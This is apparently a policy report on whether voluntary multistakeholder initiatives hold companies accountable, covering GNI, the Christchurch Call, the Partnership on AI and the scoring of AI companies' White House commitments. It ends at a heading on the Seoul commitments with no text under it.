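The last finding is that there is little evidence of impact. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their impact on the affected people. Many pointed to their size instead, such as the number of factories they had audited. Outside researchers had mostly studied farming and forestry, and their results were mixed and inconclusive.

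The counts of missing procedures are the most reliable part of the study, because anyone can check them against the initiatives' own documents. The conclusion that the initiatives failed is less certain, because the study does not compare members with similar companies that never joined, and finding no evidence of an effect does not show that there was none. MSI Integrity was also about to start promoting worker- and community-owned businesses, so it had a stake in concluding that cooperation with ordinary corporations does not work.

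### Good for learning, poor for accountability

MSI Integrity considers the initiatives suitable for building trust, sharing knowledge, experimenting and engaging companies, and sometimes for spreading norms or reforming policy. It considers them unsuitable for protecting rights, holding companies accountable or compensating victims. On the five-step scale, they can get as far as adoption but rarely do well at checked practice or effect on harm.

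The study gives two causes. The initiatives work from the top down, so they miss what the affected people know, including which abuses matter most and whether a measure is working. Companies also kept their independence at every stage, from designing an initiative to enforcing it. An initiative can therefore help a company whose managers already want to improve, but it can do very little once they lose that desire, and in the worst cases the company leaves.

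As an alternative, MSI Integrity suggests worker-driven schemes, which workers design for themselves and which include legally enforceable standards. For example, members may have to write the standards into their contracts, so that violating them is a breach of contract. MSI Integrity also wants governments to treat every voluntary initiative as a warning that a law is missing. The case for worker-driven schemes is based more on their design than on measured results, and MSI Integrity says in its study that the effectiveness of private governance needs more research. The schemes may also be hard to copy in AI, because farm workers share an employer and can organise, while the people an AI system harms may be strangers in different countries who do not know that it affected them.

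### Freeman's reply

Bennett Freeman, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, answered the study in an essay for Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. He had co-founded GNI and led the process behind the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which cover how oil and mining companies use guards, police and soldiers. He had also served on the boards of the Fair Labor Association, which works on conditions in clothing and farm supply chains, and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which has companies and governments disclose payments for oil, gas and minerals.

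Freeman thinks it is too early to declare such bodies unfit. Their founders meant them to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and expected law to reinforce them later. They brought together people who had mostly never met and got them to agree on a baseline for judging companies. He thinks the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights have since set a minimum standard for this wider system of protection without limiting how far it can go. In his view, the better initiatives also hold companies accountable by requiring them to show campaign groups what they have done to keep their commitments.

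Freeman admits that it is hard to show that commitments directly affect outcomes, or even correlate with them. Rights violations that were prevented and lives that a safeguard saved are even harder to count. He also concedes faults in all four initiatives. The Fair Labor Association had no trade unions on its board, the Voluntary Principles were too secretive, some governments harassed anti-corruption activists who worked with the transparency initiative, and people thought GNI covered more than it did. He wants initiatives to fix these weaknesses and to work alongside legislation, lawsuits, unions, investors and worker-driven schemes.

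Both sides want binding law and value the initiatives as places to learn, but they disagree about whether the existing accountability procedures are strong enough to be worth keeping. Freeman's point about prevention is correct, but it could be used to defend an initiative that prevented nothing just as well as one that prevented a great deal. It also applies to some outcomes more than others, because outsiders can count wages, injuries and factory fires before and after a company joins but can rarely count the censorship orders that a government decided not to send.

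### The Global Network Initiative's assessments

GNI is a good test of both positions because it has assessed its member companies for over a decade. It was founded in 2008 and brings together technology companies, civil-society groups, academics and investors. Its principles cover how companies respond when governments demand that they censor content or hand over users' data. It now also convenes discussions on AI.

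An accredited assessor reviews a company's internal systems, interviews employees and studies examples of how the company handled real demands. The assessor's report goes confidentially to a committee and to the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), according to GNI's *Foster Accountability*. The board then decides whether the company is making "a good faith effort" to implement the principles, with improvement over time, according to GNI's *The Assessment Toolkit*. GNI later publishes a summary that combines the cases and anonymizes some of them, so that companies can keep resisting excessive government demands, according to its *Assessment Reports*.

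| Assessment cycle | Companies assessed | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 3 | All in compliance |
| 2015/16 | 5 | All compliant |
| 2018/19 | 11 | Companies "make progress" |
| 2021/22 | 11 | All making good-faith efforts, with improvement over time |
| 2025, first part of the fifth cycle | 6 | Account of strengths and recommendations |

The procedure partly supports Freeman. In the 2021/22 cycle, assessors examined thousands of pages of documents, conducted 114 interviews and reviewed 88 cases, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). Few companies would show outsiders that much unless they had already committed to it. In *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*, the civil-society group Access Now, which later resigned from the Partnership on AI, called the first round a step forward.

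The board's verdicts are less impressive. All 19 that it reached in 2013/14, 2015/16 and 2021/22 were favourable. When it found five companies "compliant" in the second cycle, the Global Network Initiative explained that this meant good-faith efforts and improvement, so a company could pass even if it had handled some demands badly. Every member may have deserved to pass, but outsiders cannot tell, because much of the evidence is confidential and the board includes company representatives.

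Some members wanted a stricter system. New York University's business and human rights centre left GNI in February 2016. *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (Labowitz and Posner, 2016) explains that the centre's directors had asked for a "credible and transparent system" for evaluating companies and saw too little interest in one on the board. Freeman complained that GNI's assessments leave out how companies moderate content and how they use customers' data for their own purposes, although people assume that GNI protects free expression and privacy online in general. MSI Integrity found similarly misleading scope in other initiatives.

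The 2025 assessments give a better idea of what the process changes. In *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*, Samaya Anjum of GNI (2026) writes that Verizon has a team of lawyers who review high-risk government demands, and that Meta uses formal thresholds to decide when to assess a human rights risk. Zoom, assessed for the first time, was advised to set up a dedicated human rights function under senior management, and the Wikimedia Foundation was advised to write down standard procedures for answering governments. Anjum also reports that Google built the risk assessments required by the EU's Digital Services Act into processes that GNI's principles had already influenced.

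Google's case supports Freeman's claim that voluntary work can prepare companies for legal requirements, though the account comes from GNI itself. MSI Integrity would add that regulators should not accept membership as proof that a company has done its duty. On the five-step scale, GNI has clearly reached adoption, and it has reached checked practice for companies' internal procedures if readers accept confidential evidence. It has not shown an effect on harm, which would require measuring how much censorship or surveillance its members prevented.

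### Do voluntary promises restrain companies or protect them?

The dispute over these initiatives is part of a wider argument about corporate promises. Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical language, or a seat in a respectable forum, to look responsible without changing much. They fear that it also delays regulation by leading politicians to believe that somebody is already dealing with the problem. MSI Integrity similarly warns that weak standards with reassuring names can hide continuing abuses.

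Defenders reply that even an exaggerated promise can be useful. In a 2013 article, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that "aspirational talk", or what companies say about ideals they have not yet met, can lead to change. They also argued that a gap between words and conduct is not always hypocrisy. Employees may start to take the ideal seriously, and campaigners can quote it when the company falls short.

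In 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested part of the critics' argument in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. But the experiments did not test whether this changed what legislatures did. The EU eventually passed the Digital Services Act, which now binds several GNI members, and nobody can say whether it would have done so sooner without GNI.

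The defenders' argument needs a different test, in which somebody checks whether signatories kept their public promises and sees what happens when the results are bad. The advisers to the Christchurch Call, an initiative against terrorist content online, attempted this in 2022.

### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Platforms removed millions of copies of the video in the first 24 hours, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*. Two months later Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Christchurch Call, a set of 25 voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in November 2023.

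The Christchurch Call's main practical product is a crisis protocol that lets governments and companies coordinate quickly when an attack has an online component. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call* lists three such protocols, none of which existed in March 2019, although one belongs to the industry and another to Europe. The ministry also credits the Call with giving the industry's counter-terrorism forum independence and its own resources.

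The protocol has had at least one apparent success, helping companies take down footage of a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). In the same article, Ardern said companies had often failed to use the protocols properly in the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and that some were moderating less content than before. She blamed budget and job cuts.

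Investors were also pressing the platforms at the time, which makes it hard to know what to credit to the Call. A group led by New Zealand's public funds, with backing from 105 other investors around the world, lobbied Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company after the attack. In late 2020 Facebook told the group that the charter of its board's audit and risk committee now explicitly covered the sharing of content that broke its rules. The investors called this change "directly attributable" to their campaign, according to NZ Super Fund's *Collaborative engagement with social media concludes*. Brainbox, a consultancy they commissioned to study the platforms' new measures, judged that these would probably limit the spread of a similar video very effectively but could not entirely prevent another such incident.

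The researcher Bronwyn Howell doubts that the Call made much difference. In *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call* (2024), she points out that Google developed a tool that the Call promoted for smaller platforms, and thinks it "highly likely" that such tools would have appeared anyway. Her argument is stronger for the tools, which a company can build alone, than for the crisis protocol, which requires coordination with governments and competitors.

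The Call's advisory network, made up of more than 50 civil-society organisations and individuals, tested the commitments directly. In May 2022 it began to evaluate ten signatories at its own expense: Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. The evaluators sent surveys and did their own research. When they showed the drafts to the signatories, senior officials objected. The network's members heard that some countries would refuse to deal with it if it published, and most members voted to withhold the individual reports. Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project left in protest and wrote in *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023) that the process offered only an "appearance of accountability".

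The network did publish a summary. The network had found declarations of intent much more easily than evidence that signatories had carried out their commitments, and signatories rarely identified any work as a response to the Call. Crump (2024) reported in *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports* that New Zealand officials had confirmed the secretariat's worry that publishing the reports could undermine trust among participants. A spokesperson said that leaders had since endorsed a new process for evaluating the Call.

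This is fairly strong evidence against the optimistic view of promises. The commitments gave civil society something to check, as the defenders predict, but the signatories could stop the results from embarrassing them because the evaluators wanted to keep their access. The episode also shows a drawback of the trust that convenings build, since people who value a relationship may keep quiet about the other side's failures to protect it.

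Paul Ash, who runs the foundation that now supports the Call, defended its approach in October 2026 in *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*. He argues that no single group can deal with online harms because they cross borders and involve difficult trade-offs between safety and rights. He also says that attention and money have moved to new AI forums, leaving fewer places for sustained work, even though many AI problems resemble ones that people in online safety have handled for years. He offers the crisis protocol as his clearest example of success. He does not mention the withheld evaluations or give figures for how much less terrorist content people now see.

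Ash also points to the foundation's new AI safety benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond over several turns to someone who may be drifting towards violence. The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* reports that the foundation's researchers have used it on 11 chatbots. This approach avoids some of the trouble the advisory network had, because researchers can question a public chatbot without a signatory's cooperation. But Ash told GZERO Media, in *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization*, that the biggest risk probably comes from models whose safeguards somebody has removed, and that the benchmark will not fix that.

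## The Partnership on AI, 2016 to 2026

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit that brings companies, campaign groups, universities and news organisations together to produce voluntary guidance on AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, according to *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's timeline for its tenth anniversary. The Christchurch Call, by contrast, was launched by governments. In the timeline, PAI says it inspired a technical standard, influenced DeepMind and Meta, and launched a widely used database of AI failures. Accounts from outside PAI support each claim in part. The strongest case is DeepMind, which made PAI's advice on paying data workers part of its own rules.

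### Members, money and guidance

By October 2020 PAI had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits or civic and human rights groups, VentureBeat reported. By July 2026 it had more than 150 in over 20 countries, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). The partner list in PAI's report on 2025 includes OpenAI, Apple, the BBC, UNICEF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It also includes the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, which organised some of the meetings described earlier, but not Anthropic, Mistral or the large Chinese developers.

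Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47%. PAI spent 79% of its money on programmes, research and policy. In 2019 PAI projected revenue of $8.1 million, and Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) inferred from this that each of its 23 for-profit members paid a low to mid six-figure sum. That is a small amount for a large company, but PAI would notice losing it. When the founders announced the partnership, they promised corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on the board. This stops companies from outvoting everyone else, but it doesn't make PAI less dependent on their money.

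PAI's guidance on data work began when partners asked for advice, and staff talked with them to find out what was needed. In 2020 PAI ran workshops with people from industry, civil society and universities, and in 2021 it published a white paper. Staff then tried out the recommendations at one company and published the resulting tools for others, as Jindal (2022) recounts in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*. Partners choose whether to adopt the guidance. VentureBeat found that PAI rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had weakened a text that affected it.

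### The C2PA standard

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops an open standard for recording where a photo, video or other file came from and how people have edited it. According to PAI's timeline, conversations among members at their third all-partner meeting in 2019 inspired the coalition's creation.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft describes a smaller role for PAI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019, the director of a news organisation asked him what anyone could do about deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos of things that never happened. Horvitz sketched a solution soon afterwards and developed it with Microsoft colleagues. They found support at the BBC, and a PAI working group introduced them to people at CBC Radio Canada and The New York Times who already had similar ideas. The four organisations set up Project Origin. In its design, a publisher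 signs a digital fingerprint of a video, and the viewer's browser checks the signature.

The coalition grew out of both Project Origin and the Content Authenticity Initiative. Adobe had founded the initiative in late 2019 with The New York Times and Twitter, according to C2PA. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies formed the coalition in February 2021 (C2PA, 2021).

Horvitz was one of PAI's first co-chairs, so he had little reason to understate its role. By his account, PAI introduced people who were already working on the same problem, which may have saved them months. But Microsoft's idea began elsewhere, and large media and technology companies could probably have found one another without PAI. So the claim that members "envisioned" the coalition at a PAI meeting is too strong.

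### DeepMind's rules for data work

AI developers need people to label images, clean data and judge models' answers, work that PAI calls data enrichment. Many of these workers face poor conditions, lack formal protections and are continents away from the companies that use the results.

DeepMind already had an ethics committee for behavioural research, but its rules covered volunteers, whose payment could not depend on completing a task successfully, so those rules were a poor fit for paid data workers. The company found no established standard and turned to PAI's white paper. Staff of both organisations spent about a year developing the paper into a two-page guide, a review process and supporting tools. Two research teams tested these before DeepMind introduced them across the company.

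The rules require researchers, without exception, to pay at least the local living wage and give workers a way to contact them. Researchers may not reject large batches of work without a reason, a practice that often costs workers their wages and lowers their ratings. They may use vendors only if workers receive cash instead of vouchers. Staff from DeepMind's ethics, legal, security and other teams review each project. On pay, the rules are stricter than most of the supply-chain standards that MSI Integrity compared.

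Writing for DeepMind in *Best practices for data enrichment*, Paterson and Hawkins (2022) confirmed that the company had adopted the rules and based them on PAI's paper. This is good evidence of adoption, because the rules match the paper, the paper came first and DeepMind acknowledges the connection. DeepMind's researchers were already asking for guidance, so the company would probably have written some anyway, though perhaps with weaker rules on pay.

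Neither organisation showed that workers were better off. Paterson and Hawkins wrote that the new process had improved the experience of the people doing the tasks, but they gave no figures. In the case study that PAI published the same day, Jindal wrote that it was difficult to assess the effect on workers so soon. DeepMind's researchers had told her team in interviews and surveys that the process was efficient, and the team still hoped to get feedback from workers. Some platforms disclosed only a worker's country, so researchers could set pay using a national average that was too low for an expensive city. Jindal also wrote that PAI was "not positioned to audit" companies, so the rules count as adopted but not as checked in practice.

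### Meta's training log

In May 2021 PAI published six recommendations on responsible publication of AI research. One was that researchers disclose more in their papers, including how much computing power they used. A year later Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, with its development notes and a daily training log. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) attributed the release of the notes to PAI's guidelines and to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

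Meta did cite PAI, and because it promised to publish the log in full, outsiders could confirm that it had done so. It is less clear that Meta published the log because of PAI, since it also cited NIST and its own commitment to open science. Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice* acknowledges that PAI consulted Meta while developing the recommendations, so the company may have been following advice it helped to shape. Meta released OPT-175B as a research model under a noncommercial licence, and publishing its log did not commit the company to do the same for the products it sells.

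### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, started the AI Incident Database with PAI's sponsorship. PAI launched it publicly in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports, according to PAI's *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*. The database follows the example of aviation, where investigators publish detailed findings about accidents so the whole industry can learn from them. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database. PAI staff contributed to its early stages, according to the AI Incident Database.

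People do use the AI Incident Database. By November 2025 it covered more than 1,200 incidents, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that sorts the database's reports by type and severity of harm, and Time has used the tracker's figures. The database's editors have advised companies and governments that want to build their own incident databases, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). After one group of researchers used the database in an undergraduate course, students understood AI harms better and felt more urgency about them.

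The database has been less useful to the corporate product managers, risk officers and engineers who were its main intended audience. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in *From Incidents to Insights*. They accept earlier criticism that the database falls short of its original mission because most entries rely on news stories, which rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. The editors tried to fill the gap by looking for public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses.

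Richards and her colleagues think the database is more valuable as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react when AI fails. It cannot show whether AI is becoming safer, because the number of recorded incidents depends on what journalists cover and what the editors have time to enter. One editor, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902 new incidents, while the next named contributor has added 93. Atherton told Time that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny.

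### The Synthetic Media Framework

PAI has followed up its Synthetic Media Framework more than most of its other guidance. Synthetic media are images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. PAI launched the framework in 2023 with ten founding supporters. It sets out voluntary practices for builders of synthetic media tools, creators who use them, and distributors such as social media platforms.

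Supporters agreed to promote these practices, which centre on consent and disclosure. Creators should have consent from the people they depict, and audiences should be able to tell when AI has generated or changed what they see. Disclosure can be direct, such as a label that viewers notice, or indirect, such as a watermark or file metadata that software can read.

PAI then collected case studies in which supporters described how they had applied the framework. Sixteen organisations had reported by the end of 2024, including Adobe, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and the BBC. Google and two civil-society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa, wrote the final round of case studies. In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) drew recommendations for PAI from the cases of 18 supporters.

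Leibowicz and Cardona concluded from the cases that a simple label saying whether AI was involved is not enough, and that viewers need to know who made something and how. They also noticed that companies used different signals. Google put information behind a "learn more" link or three dots, while Adobe used a "Cr" symbol. They recommended that companies use a consistent signal but be free to design what appears after a user clicks on it. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, described how the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used a halo effect to disclose altered faces without spoiling the film.

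The recommendations also indicate how much was unfinished in June 2025. Leibowicz and Cardona were still asking the industry to agree on which edits matter enough to disclose. They also wanted platforms to publish regular compliance reports and test whether viewers understood the labels. These requests suggest that PAI's supporters were not yet doing these things consistently.

The cases are weak evidence of changed practice. Each supporter wrote about itself and had an obvious interest in looking responsible. A case can show that a company has a policy or a label, but not that it would have lacked one without the framework. Google's case, for example, is titled *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, which credits the company's own research. There is also no comparison with similar companies that did not sign up. Leibowicz and Cardona call the cases a "limited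 sample" and state that the recommendations are PAI's own, so the supporters may not have accepted them.

The exercise fits MSI Integrity's view that such initiatives are better for learning than for accountability. Researchers could run a more convincing test, without relying on supporters' own reports, by uploading AI-generated videos to every supporter's platform and to several others, then counting how many carried a visible label. Repeating the test each year would show whether supporters improved faster than the others. Leibowicz and Cardona suggest only that organisations "consider" third-party verification for high-stakes uses.

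### Why Access Now and Baidu left

Access Now, a digital rights group, joined PAI in 2019 hoping to help create and enforce ways of holding AI developers accountable. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020. Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role in PAI was shrinking, and that it had seen no sign that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly.

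In the letter, Access Now also objected that deep disagreement among PAI's members limited what it could produce. Access Now wanted red lines, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. PAI had published an educational resource on facial recognition without taking a position on whether anyone should use it. Its members included the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans, and Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of the technology. Both companies had announced temporary halts on sales to police that June, during mass protests in the United States.

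Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had made some incremental changes, and mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a competition to detect deepfakes. She described work on fairness that had influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most effect, and that it was not always the best organisation to take a stance.

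Lyons was partly right about time, since DeepMind adopted the data-work rules two years later. But DeepMind's own researchers had requested the rules, and the company expected them to save time and improve its data. A ban on facial recognition would have cost some members business. Access Now's objection was mainly about such conflicts with members' business interests, so DeepMind's example does not answer it. PAI did oppose some uses of AI, including a racially biased tool that the US Bureau of Prisons used in 2020 to help decide whom to release early. It did not oppose uses of technology that influential members were selling.

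Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were all members in 2020 but are not on PAI's 2025 partner list. They may have left for different reasons from Access Now, but their departure left PAI with fewer prominent critics of surveillance among its members. After its Geneva forum in July 2026, PAI also acknowledged that AI governance meetings, including its own, are often too expensive for civil society and people from poorer countries to attend because they take place in costly cities.

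The search company Baidu became PAI's first Chinese member in October 2018, Partnership on AI announced, and left in 2020. Lyons said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, while Baidu said it was discussing a renewal, according to the Wired report that Slashdot quoted. Money alone seems unlikely to explain the departure, because Baidu had $15.4 billion in revenue in 2019 and the dues were probably under a million dollars. Relations between the United States and China were also getting worse. No other Chinese company had joined by then, and Baidu is not on the 2025 list. PAI's partners therefore write guidance for a global industry without any of the Chinese companies that develop many of the best open-weight models.

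### The 2026 report on 13 model providers

PAI has also begun to assess companies from the outside. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines how well 13 companies publicly document what happens after they release a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others can build products. The companies are Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

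The method began with the 2025 report *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya of PAI held working-group discussions and a workshop to agree on four good practices, then looked for public evidence that companies followed them. For the 2026 edition, they divided the practices into 19 processes, such as publishing usage statistics by country, and reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. For each practice, they rated the leading companies' progress separately from that of other companies.

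| Practice | What a company might publish | Progress by leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Use by country, sector or purpose | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Energy use, emissions, effects on jobs | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Summaries of safety incidents and the company's response | Moderate | Limited |
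| Share user feedback | Summaries of complaints and what followed | Moderate | Moderate |

PAI's summary gives two different ratings for the rest of the field on usage information, so the size of the gap between it and the leading companies is unclear, though the gap on incidents is clearer. Leading companies have improved at sharing usage information since 2025, when Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence of it and singled out Anthropic's reports as an early example. But the ratings measure progress, so a company that started from almost nothing can make moderate progress and still publish very little.

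The report is most useful on what the public still doesn't know. Companies report child sexual abuse material that their systems generate or receive, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. They measure environmental effects in different ways, so the results are hard to compare. They also collect more feedback on security than on wider safety problems. Nearly four years after DeepMind adopted its rules on data work, PAI found that the companies had not published research on worker abuse or the risks in how they source labour.

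Other researchers have reached gloomier conclusions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 to 40, and that they were especially opaque about how people use their models and with what effects. Some of the fall may come from that year's changes to the index's indicators. *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (2025) finds that companies' own reporting is sparse and often superficial, and has declined on bias and environmental impact. It also reports, from interviews, that companies often give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell a product or satisfy a regulator. This is a problem for PAI because following its guidance usually does neither.

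PAI's review has two further limits. It relies on public documents, so it can show that a company disclosed something but not that the information was accurate or complete. Seven of the 13 companies are also PAI partners, and companies provide more than half of PAI's revenue. PAI did publish unflattering findings, which counts in its favour. But its headline ratings apply to groups of companies, so a low rating for "the rest of the field" doesn't embarrass any particular company.

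### The Global AI Progress Hub

In July 2026 PAI announced a more ambitious tracking effort, the Global AI Progress Hub, which will record organisations' actions on responsible AI, their progress and the outcomes. It will also follow commitments from international summits. According to Partnership on AI (2026), the organisations will supply the information themselves, PAI will host it, and public access is due in spring 2027. A separate annual report will assess whether the recorded actions produce results.

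Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, said that the field has plenty of principles but lacks "proof". She made the announcement during the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where she co-led a session. The Hub alone will not provide that proof, because an organisation can enter its successes and leave out everything else. PAI named two early contributors, neither of which develops frontier models: BBC StoryWorks, which had earlier produced a video series with PAI, and a New America project on AI for middle powers.

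Only the annual report could provide a real check. PAI describes it as independent and says that a working group from inside and outside its community will guide the method. The report's independence will depend on who chooses that group, who pays for the work and whether companies can delay or remove a bad result. The advisers to the Christchurch Call withheld their individual evaluations after signatories objected, so PAI would do well to settle these questions before it has findings to publish.

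The Hub would also need to record promises before anyone knows whether the organisation kept them. Each entry should state what the organisation will do, by when and what evidence it will provide, and should stay visible if the deadline passes. The Hub should also list companies that submit nothing, or it will mainly attract those with good results to report. Most importantly, somebody other than the company needs to test the evidence. DeepMind's living-wage rule would be a good first case. The company could publish what it paid in each place alongside the local living wage, and let an outside auditor compare its payment records with what the workers say they received.

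## The company promises made at the White House and in Seoul

Outside researchers have checked two sets of company promises in roughly the way PAI's Hub would need to. Sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. In May 2024 sixteen companies, nine of which had also made the White House commitments, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. The Seoul signatories had to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025, and most eventually did. California and New York have since made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. But several leading companies have weakened their promises to stop work on a model they cannot make safe.

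### The eight White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

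*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public record. The table gives the average score for each commitment.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models, internally and with outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security | 35% |
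| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Protect the learned numbers that make up an unreleased model from theft and insiders | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Content provenance | Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
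| Public reporting | Publish each model's capabilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias and other harms, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate students, workers and citizens | 35% |

The commitments covered less than the table suggests. In July 2023 they applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. The commitments were three pages long, with no deadlines and no one to monitor progress.

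### How the companies scored

Wang and her colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point on an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the full team settled the rest.

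The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Every company had published its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, by signing agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

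The 17% score for protecting model weights is based on three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Three indicators for 16 companies give 48 possible points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other 11 companies earned none. The total was eight points, or 16.7%.

The paper is inconsistent about this figure. Its text lists Palantir among the companies with no points, but its detailed tables give Palantir all three, which would make the average 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. The discrepancy hardly affects the overall average, which is 53.3% with Palantir's three points and 52.7% without them.

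A bigger problem is that the researchers inconsistently scored commitments that did not apply to a company. Many firms earned full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images because they made no audio or image models. But companies that largely do not develop models could score zero on weight security for failing to describe how they protected model weights. The gap between 92% and 17% is therefore partly an effect of the scoring. The eight companies that did make audio or image models averaged 84% on marking AI-generated content, still the highest average for any commitment.

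### What the scores cannot show

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and the signatories have good reason to keep their model security measures secret from thieves. Asking the companies directly revealed little more. When MIT Technology Review contacted the first seven signatories a year after they signed, six replied. Wang and her colleagues report that the magazine found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of sharing information or rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

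A high score does not prove much either, because the commitments were loosely worded. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also judged themselves generously. Salesforce cited its bounty programme as evidence that it had kept the commitment on third-party reporting, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

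The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the promises changed anything. The researchers did not score the signatories before they signed, or score any companies that never signed. Their automated search covered actions since the beginning of 2023, months before the first companies signed. Many companies earned their provenance points by using the C2PA standard, which comes from a coalition formed in 2021.

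The scores also suggest that careful companies signed first. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined that September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. Wang and her colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first signatories' existing business practices. They recommend that future signatories report within about six months on what they did for each commitment, and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

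### What the Seoul signatories promised

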